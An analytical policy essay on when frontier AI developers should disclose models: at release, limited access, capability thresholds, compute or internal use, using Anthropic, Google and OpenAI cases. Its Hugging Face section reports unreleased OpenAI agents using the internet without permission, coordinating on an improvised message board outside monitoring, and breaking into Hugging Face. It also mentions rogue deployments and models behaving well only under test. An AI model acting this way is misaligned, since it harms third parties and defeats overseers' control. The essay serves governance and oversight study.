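The paperwork alone seems unlikely to have this effect. A card costs very little compared with what a leading model can earn, and companies were writing cards before any law required them. CDT identifies two larger burdens, a delayed launch and the damage to a company's reputation from describing a dangerous capability in public. Both grow as models become more capable. But a developer that holds a model back to avoid them gives up the model's sales.

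Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, it said, but still wrote a full system card. This is evidence against the worry that developers will withhold models to avoid disclosure. The worry would be stronger if a launch required a regulator's approval, because a company cannot obtain approval just by writing more documentation.

### What counts as a release

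Google's "experimental" label shows one way a developer could avoid a rule that requires disclosure at public release. Google first called its March model a preview, then renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" in a later version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The names made no difference to the people who could already use the model. A release rule should therefore depend on who has access to a model, whatever the company calls it.

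Updates are harder to handle. CDT notes that developers increasingly make frequent small changes to existing models. Each may be too minor to justify a new card, but together they can change a model considerably. Anthropic's proposal covers the addition of a "substantial and new capability", so it would not cover a model that improves a little every month.

A company can also build a new product around an old model by giving it tools, a memory and permission to act. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of such products, called AI agents. The researchers judged that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those had any published safety evaluations. The developer of the underlying model may have published a card, but a test of the model alone would miss risks that come from the agent's tools and permissions.

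The most important question is whether limited access counts, since developers now often give their strongest models to selected partners first.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after internal use began on 24 February. That day it also gave partners access to the model and published a system card and a separate risk report. A leak on 26 March had already revealed that the model existed.

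The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, they included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations. The same article reports that the card was 244 pages long, although almost nobody could use the model.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that day that Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos. In the model's card, Anthropic described its decision "to release the model to a small number of partners" but also wrote that "the model has not been released". It said this was the first model for which it had published a card without making the model generally available, and that it thought the findings were worth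 documenting anyway. It did not claim that a rule about public release required it to publish the card.

The distinction became more important when Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to the list of past announcements in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Under a strict public-release rule, Anthropic would not have had to publish a card for Mythos Preview. If it had done only what the rule required, its first card for a model of this class would have come with Fable 5 in June.

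### Google's two-week previews

Google also gave its newest models to partners first, but without a model card on the first day. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners got Argon on 30 September, 13 days before its wide release. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 28 October that only selected defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use Carbon, Argon's stronger successor, and that Google had not yet published a technical report. Google wanted to gather feedback and improve its safeguards before giving more people access.

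By then, Google had published Carbon's scores on a range of benchmarks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked it first on its index the same day. Google also described internal teams watching the model run for days, so its staff had already been using it for demanding work. The public could learn how well Carbon did on coding tests before they could read a safety card. Google DeepMind's list still had no card for Carbon when its newest entry was dated 5 November, eight days into limited access.

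*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 10 November, again 13 days after the first partners got the model. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the release covered paying developers, businesses and consumers with a subscription starting at $100 a month. Counting limited access as release would have made Google's deadline less than two weeks earlier, but it would have given Mythos Preview a deadline of 7 April instead of none.

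There is a good case for counting the start of a partner programme as a public release. The start is usually public, so outsiders could still see whether a card was missing. The developer has announced the model by then, so it has less to keep secret. Giving more than 40 organisations access also creates some of the risks of release, because any of them could misuse the model or lose control of their accounts.

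The rule would have to exclude outsiders who only test the model, though. Government bodies and other groups received Mythos Preview for testing before Anthropic wrote the card, and their results went into its assessment. If giving the model to a tester triggered the disclosure requirement, developers would have a reason to avoid outside tests. Disclosure could sensibly be due on the first day an outside organisation uses the model for its own work. Even then, a developer might delay giving a model to defenders until its card was ready, which could leave software flaws unfixed for longer. Requiring only a short summary on the first day, with the full card to follow, would reduce that delay.

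For Model M, the choice moves the deadline by three months.

| When the rule requires a card | Date | Days after internal use began | Days after M crossed its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At limited access | 1 April | 90 | 59 |
| At public release | 1 July | 181 | 150 |
| At public release, plus 30 days to fix a missing card | 31 July | 211 | 180 |

If M's developer cancelled the July launch and kept M with its partners, only the first version of the rule would require a card.

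## Disclosure when a capability is reached

A release rule never applies to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not intend to sell. A capability trigger would cover the model if it could do something dangerous or important enough to count.

*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in October 2024, proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a "novel and major capability". The developer's own safety plan would determine which capabilities count. The developer would disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how, and could stay anonymous by reporting through a government body. The paper was written by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just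 vetoed, but both thought the public knew too little about what the leading companies were building.

In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball used Anthropic as an example. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level for models that reached certain capability thresholds. Under Ball's proposal, Anthropic would tell the public when it first saw that a model had moved it from ASL-2 to ASL-3. Because this trigger depends on the company's own plan, Ball would also require every frontier developer to publish one.

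Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a similar case in 2025. He told Transformer that developers should disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. The article gives the example of a model that can explain new routes to biological weapons. Biosecurity experts can do more if they learn about this capability before the model is released.

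### Four steps, and the delay at each

A rule that requires disclosure when a model reaches a capability threshold works only if someone defines the threshold, the developer tests often enough to notice when a model crosses it, someone decides that the crossing has happened, and the developer publishes.

Ball and Kokotajlo leave the definition to each company. A company with a strict plan would therefore disclose more than one with a vague plan, and any company could postpone a disclosure by rewriting its plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), written for the US government, recommends common standards, drawn up under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for how and when developers measure critical capabilities. METR gives "human uplift" experiments as an example of how to set a threshold. These experiments compare how well people perform steps of a dangerous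 task when using the model and when using ordinary tools such as search engines. The threshold is a specified difference in performance.

Testing is expensive, and deadlines can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best results from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or try a problem several times. A developer that tests on schedule can still fail to notice that a model has reached a new capability if the tests don't bring out the model's full abilities.

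Deciding whether a model has reached a capability can take longer than testing for it. In their article, Ball and Kokotajlo start the disclosure period when a developer "first observes" the capability, but on the podcast Ball described a company that sees it and is "really convinced". For OpenAI's Astra, those two moments were 25 days apart. Ball's example, Anthropic's move to ASL-3 safeguards, was also unclear at the time. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, and announced this on the day the model launched.

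Publication adds a final delay. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose certain risks well beyond those of any model it has already analysed publicly. These risks are serious misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, and automated research. A new ability to help with biological weapons would not trigger this deadline while the model remained internal.

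The delays add up:

time from crossing to disclosure = wait for the next test + time to decide + time allowed for publication

In the simplest case, Model M's developer runs the right test on 1 February, recognises that day that the model has reached the capability, and tells the public within a few days. The next table uses more realistic delays of 25 days to decide, as for Astra, and 30 days to publish.

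| When the developer tests | Notices the crossing | Decides | Must disclose by | Days after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 1 February | 1 February | 26 February | 28 March | 55 |
| Every three months from 1 January | 1 April | 26 April | 26 May | 114 |
| Every six months from 1 January | 1 July | 26 July | 25 August | 205 |

With tests every six months, the public would learn of the crossing almost eight weeks after M went on sale. So a capability trigger can be slower than a release trigger if the rule does not also set how often developers must test.

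### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research automation shows how much judgement can go into a definition. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One criterion in Anthropic's policy is whether its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

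The other is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

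Requiring both comparisons makes the test stricter. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools have kept it steady, then progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them. The threshold is still not met, because the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic added this clarification in July and conceded in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

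#### Why 9 becomes 81

A footnote in the policy explains what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its "effective" scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold, as if it had used nine times the computing power with its old methods. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. The second year multiplies the result of the first, so the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. At *r* times the normal pace, the yearly gain is 9 to the power *r*.

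The difference between the two rates is large over a year but small over a month. A ninefold yearly gain is about 20% a month, and an 81-fold yearly gain is about 44%. After six months, the totals are threefold and ninefold. A developer that looks at only a few weeks of noisy test scores could easily mistake one rate for the other.

Doubling progress also takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which AI tools speed up the search for better methods but do not directly give the company more chips. In Anthropic's example, computing power still grows threefold, so the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3) has to come from efficiency. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast as usual. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing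 power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or ninefold.

| Pace of overall progress | Yearly gain in effective scale | Gain from better methods | Speed-up in research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | None |
| 1.5 times normal | 27-fold | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| Double | 81-fold | 27-fold | 9-fold |

Cotra's own range is four- to ninefold at the start and perhaps tenfold by now, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. All these figures are rough and depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

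The calculation shows that whether Anthropic had passed the threshold depends on the meaning of one phrase in its definition. In February 2026 the policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the progress itself. Staff who worked with Claude Mythos Preview that spring reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic had therefore already passed the threshold if it meant doubled productivity, but if it meant doubled progress, a true fourfold gain would have brought the company only to the middle row of the table.

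### Who decides that it has happened

An earlier version of the threshold had already become hard to apply. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

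Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but a disclosure duty tied to the old threshold would have disappeared just as the answer became doubtful. For the new version, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that month that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

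By the autumn, Anthropic and outsiders were giving different answers about the new threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Not met |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus for investors | May "imminently" be met |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly met by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra's essay | Already met |
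| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by that model, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met |

The August report was less firm than its conclusion suggests. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa reported that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The dispute was about whether Anthropic had already met the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

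Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. In October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this on observations of current models.

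The system card from the day before is consistent with this, because it covers one model, while the acceleration test concerns the whole company's pace. A company can meet that test without any single model crossing a threshold, so a rule that begins "when a model reaches a capability" would fit the test badly.

Counting expected acceleration lets Anthropic disclose earlier. Test scores show faster progress only after the work behind them is over, so a company that waits for proof will disclose late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than tests. METR saw forecasts for future models during its work at Anthropic, and the company redacted them from the published assessment. Zinner points out that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. He also found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom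 or on its policy page.

This is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo asked for, since Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold but kept its methods private. Readers learn more from a bare announcement when they can picture the capability, such as breaking into a hardened computer system. They learn little without the evidence when the threshold is a disputed estimate of a company's pace. It is also uncertain when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR found it plausible that it had done so by 15 July, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, the public heard at least 118 days later, but if the models that justify the decision do not exist yet, the disclosure was early.

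### Coarse thresholds

Greenblatt considers capability thresholds too coarse because a model can improve a great deal without crossing one, and when it does cross one, the public learns only that it has. The August report, for example, gave the answer "not met" for an acceleration threshold of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

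More thresholds would help, and Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure ones that trigger milder versions of the same precautions. Disclosure suits such thresholds well because announcing that progress is 1.5 times as fast as normal is much easier for a company than overhauling its security.

But several thresholds on one uncertain scale are less useful than they seem. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration as about 1.3 to 3, so the same evidence fits both a company that has barely passed a threshold of 1.25 and one that is far beyond 2. Early thresholds would work better if they were based on things a company can count. In 2025, METR suggested using the ratio of a developer's research spending on computing to its spending on labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers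 other measures, including the share of the company's AI research that is done by AI. Neither measures danger directly, but a sharp rise in either would give outsiders a reason to ask questions and would be harder for a company to dispute.

### Tests that models have outgrown

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test stops being useful for tracking progress when models get nearly everything right. This causes the most trouble for a company that wants to show it has *not* crossed a threshold. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a perfect score on an easy test doesn't show how much more the model can do.

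A rule could deal with this by requiring disclosure whenever the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra, and the public got the warning 25 days sooner than if the company had waited to be sure. Anthropic moved in the same direction with its 2024 policy, which required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

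The drawback is that if no test can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, every new model triggers a disclosure, and the public can no longer tell which announcements matter. After Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic addressed this problem by promising a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities, whether or not the model crossed the research threshold. Showing that a new model is stronger than an old one is usually easier than placing either on an absolute scale. The 30-day rule in the current policy also compares models, but by their risks, and the company again decides whether one model's risks "significantly exceed" another's.

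### The incentive not to look

Requiring a company to report what it finds gives it a reason to test later or less thoroughly. Under the Ball and Kokotajlo rule, a developer that tests Model M on 1 February has to make an announcement that month, while one that waits until it prepares for launch can stay silent until the summer without breaking the rule. A developer can also get this benefit without cancelling any tests, by giving the model less time on each problem, leaving out useful tools or postponing the hardest trial. Each of these choices will look like ordinary budgeting.

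Companies have strong reasons of their own to test their models. They need results to decide when to launch a model and to advertise it, and they put themselves at risk if their staff unknowingly use a dangerous one. These reasons probably keep basic tests going, but they apply less to the slow, expensive tests for dangerous capabilities that a capability trigger most depends on, because those tests rarely help sell a model.

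Fixed test dates remove much of the incentive not to test, because a developer who skips a test breaks the rule. The best interval depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy tied its tests partly to effective scale, with a full assessment after every fourfold increase. That means a test about every seven and a half months if effective scale grows ninefold a year, and less than every four months if it grows 81-fold. A schedule based on effective scale requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, while a six-month schedule would allow twice as much change between tests at the faster rate. Anthropic's current policy sets dates for its reports but no such interval for tests.

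Outside testing gives a company less control over how thoroughly its models are tested for new capabilities. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, supported the proposal but doubted that companies would consistently follow it in good faith, and also wanted compulsory third-party testing. Current outside tests only partly meet that need. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its evaluation and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. An evaluator in that position can catch bad reasoning but may not notice that a test is missing. Anthropic says it plans to place outside evaluators inside the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would make missing tests easier to spot.

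Ball relies on whistleblowers to enforce the rule. An employee who knows that the company has hidden a result has something definite to report, but one who thinks it should have tested more thoroughly has much less, unless the published safety plan promised particular tests on particular dates. A law could also start the disclosure period when a developer knew *or should have known* of a capability. A court could then penalise deliberate ignorance, though it would have to work out afterwards what a careful company would have found.

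### Training compute as a substitute

Measuring the computation used to train a model avoids most of these problems, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without testing the finished model or judging what it can do. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion active parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations.

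The United States tried this approach in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required companies to report each quarter on any such training under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. Companies would not have had to make these reports public.

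President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the draft rule lapsed without a final version. Two months later, METR recommended that developers notify the government when a training run passes a threshold of either compute or capability. The EU still uses a compute threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations.

As methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computation. In the example from Anthropic's policy, efficiency triples every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so a developer could build an equally capable model well below the American threshold. If automating AI research makes methods improve three times as fast, as in the bottom row of the pace table, this two-year fall would take eight months. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover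 more and more harmless models from smaller companies.

Training compute is also a poor measure of what a model can do. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in their skill at cyberattacks, and better tools can make a finished model more capable without further training. Passing a compute threshold is therefore a good reason to require testing, but not to announce a danger. A developer that passed the threshold would have to test on set dates and disclose the results, so it could not avoid disclosure by choosing not to test.

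If Model M is large enough, it passes a compute threshold during training, before staff begin to use it on 1 January. The government could then know about the model at least a month before M crosses its capability threshold in early February. The government would still need the developer to run the right test to learn of that crossing when it happens.

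## Disclosure when a model enters internal use

Internal use is a simpler disclosure trigger for a developer to identify than a capability, because it needs no test result to know that its staff have started working with a model. This trigger also covers models that never go on sale. For models that are released, it comes earlier than a public-release trigger, by about six months in the case of GPT-4, according to Delaney and colleagues.

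### Dangers that do not wait for a launch

The case for this trigger rests on the dangers that METR described in January 2025: theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by the model itself. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, argue that current security is probably too weak to protect internal models from sophisticated thieves, including governments. But theft is possible before a model enters internal use, and METR points out that it remains possible after a company stops its staff from using the model or withdraws it from sale. A rule aimed mainly at theft would therefore set its trigger at the end of training, or earlier. Delaney and colleagues also doubt that an internal model is any easier to steal than a public one.

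Insider misuse fits this trigger better. Customers use a model through safeguards and limited permissions, while some employees can use a helpful-only version that refuses nothing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that an employee with the right permissions can rewrite an internal system's instructions and make it cause harm, deliberately or by accident.

The model's own access also grows when staff start using it. An internal research system may be able to edit experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, whereas a customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge.

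Disclosure helps only if outsiders use it to check the safeguards and prepare, or if having to describe the safeguards makes managers look at them first. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Regulators in those industries get information while the risks are still poorly understood, whereas AI developers publish most of their information at launch.

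### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI trains several research models that it does not plan to release |
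| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents disrupt one of its internal systems |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
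| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release |

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed other training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, was still on hold on 26 August.

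The public learned of OpenAI's part in the break-in ten days after it began, and about eight weeks after the first warning signs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, so a stricter deadline for reporting incidents would have gained almost nothing.

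Earlier disclosure of the model itself might have helped Hugging Face investigate the intrusion. When the company announced the intrusion, it wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, both of which are available to anyone. It did not mention a developer's own unreleased model. A notice in June that OpenAI had a new and very persistent model might have led Hugging Face to consider that possibility.

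Disclosure would also have helped inside OpenAI. By July the company used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI had needed to state, before using the model, where its monitors ran, somebody would have had to notice the gap or write it down. That seems a stronger argument for requiring disclosure at internal use than the chance that Hugging Face would have read the notice and acted on it.

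Unlike a release trigger, an internal-use trigger probably would have covered this model, which OpenAI (2026) at first described as "pre-release". According to OpenAI's technical report, a small number of staff used the model for internal research, so a rule that applied only to widespread use might have missed it. The late-May warning signs appeared during training, so even a notice on the first day of internal use could have come after them.

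### Two definitions of internal use

Kwon and Casper count a system as internally deployed when it does operational work and nobody outside the developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that shape the developer's own research or infrastructure. These include AI research, writing machine-learning code, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core systems.

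Suppose Model M's developer uses it to write training code from January and continues to do so after launching it in July. The developer also has two other models, both unreleased. One analyzes customers' private data to make a social media feed more engaging, and staff have only tested the other so far.

| Model | Kwon and Casper: only the developer can use it | Charnock and colleagues: it performs privileged tasks |
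|---|---|---|
| M in March, writing training code | Counts | Counts |
| M in August, on sale and still writing training code | Does not count | Counts |
| The unreleased model that studies customers' data | Counts | Does not count |
| The unreleased model under test | Does not count | Does not count |

M stops meeting Kwon and Casper's definition on 1 April, when partners get access, although its work inside the company is the same as the day before. Kwon and Casper have good reason to treat secret models separately, because customers and independent researchers cannot examine them. But M could damage the next model's training code just as badly in August as in March.

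Charnock and colleagues' definition does not cover a model used to study customers, which is close to one of Kwon and Casper's examples of high-stakes internal use. Charnock and colleagues accept that unreleased models bring their own risks, but they expect any such model a company uses to do privileged work anyway. That is likely at a company that only builds AI, but less likely at one that also runs a search engine or a social network.

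Neither definition clearly covers a model that staff are only testing. OpenAI's prototype was being tested when it broke into Hugging Face, and the definitions would have covered it only because a few people also used it for research. A rule meant to prevent similar incidents would need to cover tests in which a model acts on real computer systems with its safeguards reduced.

Delaney and colleagues' definition closes most of these gaps because it covers both unreleased models and more powerful or less restricted versions of public ones. Under it, M would count in August if the staff's version could access training systems that customers' versions could not. This definition therefore seems the most suitable of the three for a trigger.

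### Finding the first day

Even with a good definition, a developer may struggle to say when internal use began, because staff can come to rely on an experimental model every day without anyone deciding to deploy it. A commercial product has numbered versions and launch dates partly because customers need it to stay stable. Kwon and Casper explain that internal systems don't have to be stable in this way. Staff can keep retraining a model on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and copy it for different jobs, after which each copy develops separately.

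In their example, a developer assesses a system in January. Throughout February, staff retrain it daily and connect it to more tools. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessed version, but the company never had to report any of the changes if it judged each one to be minor.

A rule that requires a developer to report again after a "substantial" improvement can fail if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose "substantial" means three points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, a model with weekly updates gains about 0.27 points each time, so no update comes close to three. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one it reported, the model passes three points in about 11 weeks, or in less than six if the rate of progress doubles. In this example, the choice of baseline matters more than the exact size of the threshold.

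This solves the problem for later reports but not for the first one, which needs a starting date. Mythos Preview has such a date because Anthropic reviewed it for 24 hours before opening it to staff more widely. A law could require every developer to hold a similar review and use the day it ends as the starting date. A small group might already be using the model by then, so a second trigger would help, such as the model first getting permission to change training code or start training runs. Somebody normally has to grant such permissions, which should leave a record.

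Outsiders would still be unable to see the date a model enters internal use. Kwon and Casper note that a regulator may have the power to demand documents about a model, but can use it only if it knows the model exists. This is the trigger's main weakness compared with public release. An honest developer can apply the rule reasonably well, but a dishonest one can move the date or leave out a model.

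### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal

In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues. The guide proposes that whenever developers deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to use. It is meant for companies' safety teams and goes beyond what the law requires.

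The developer first asks whether the model poses a higher risk than anything it has already released. The risk may be higher because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in an unusual way that makes harmful aims harder to rule out, for instance if it reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Adding one tool or editing an instruction does not by itself count as a higher risk.

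If the model is in scope, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues divide it into means, motive and opportunity. The developer must ask whether the model or a malicious employee could cause serious harm, would be inclined to, and would have the chance to do it unnoticed. If any of the answers has become more worrying since the last report, an update is due within 14 days. The update can be short if only part of the argument has changed. A developer with no safety case yet must write a full one.

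Some of the argument's three parts will last longer than others. A developer will have to stop claiming that its model lacks skill as models improve. Controls on access will stay convincing only if the company keeps testing them with attacks. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument to depend mostly on the model's motive in the long run, but motive is also the hardest part to measure, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

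The safety standard is relative, so a developer has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools. This keeps reports focused on what is new, but it also makes it easier for a company that has already released a risky model to justify an equally risky internal one.

A serious and unforeseen incident also calls for a new safety case, and OpenAI's experience shows how much the deadline depends on when the developer recognises such an incident. If the 14 days had started in late May, when a team first noticed agents on the internet, an update would have been due in the second week of June, a month before the intrusion. If they had started with the security incident of 5 July, it would have been due on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The later date is more realistic. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July incident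 did not know that agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, or see why it mattered.

### What the developer would report

Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions in four categories. This selection gives an idea of the detail they have in mind.

| Category | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the model a variant of one that the public can use? How does it score on tests of AI research and software engineering? In which fields, such as cyberattacks, is it a clear step ahead of public models? |
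| Usage | What kinds of work does the model do? Does it usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
| Safety measures | What monitoring and controls are in place? Has the company tried to get the model to fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? |

Some of these questions are much easier than others to answer on the first day. A developer has to decide who gets access and what to forbid before it opens a model to staff, and by then it should know which monitors are running. It can only predict how long the model will work without supervision. It has some evidence about capabilities from early test scores, but it may not have tried the model on long and difficult jobs.

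For companies that object to the full list, Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities: the concerning behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, the safety measures in place, and the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews. The first three would make a reasonable first-day notice, and the rest could follow once the company has some experience with the model. OpenAI could have written such a notice about its prototype in a page or two, and it should have mentioned the unmonitored tests under safety measures.

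After that, Charnock and colleagues would have the developer report again whenever its internal use changes significantly, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. They would also have it report any new kind of privileged task, even if it thinks its existing safety case covers the task. They acknowledge that significant changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports as a result.

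### Greenblatt's objection and his exception

Greenblatt thinks requiring disclosure when a model enters internal use would make reports even more rushed than requiring it at release does. Although he sees internal use as the main source of risk, he would not make it conditional on disclosure, at least until AI progress becomes dramatically faster.

Requiring disclosure before internal use would delay research, whereas a deadline at launch delays sales. Staff want to use a better model as soon as it is ready, and they would have to wait for whoever is writing the report. Greenblatt also expects the details of the rule to become more complicated as companies train and use models in more complicated ways. He thinks companies would resist revealing unreleased models, particularly if their rivals did not have to do the same.

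The first of these points applies mainly to a rule that blocks use until the report is finished. A 14-day allowance, or a one-page notice followed by a full report, would relieve much of the pressure. The complexity is harder to avoid, as the trouble with start dates shows. How strongly companies resist depends largely on who gets to read the report.

Greenblatt proposes instead that developers treat what they have learned from one model as evidence about the next. They would report at regular intervals and keep their safeguards strong enough for any model they had a reasonable chance of training within the following six months or so. They would then not have to issue a report before any particular model. He accepts that this works only while progress is fairly slow and steady.

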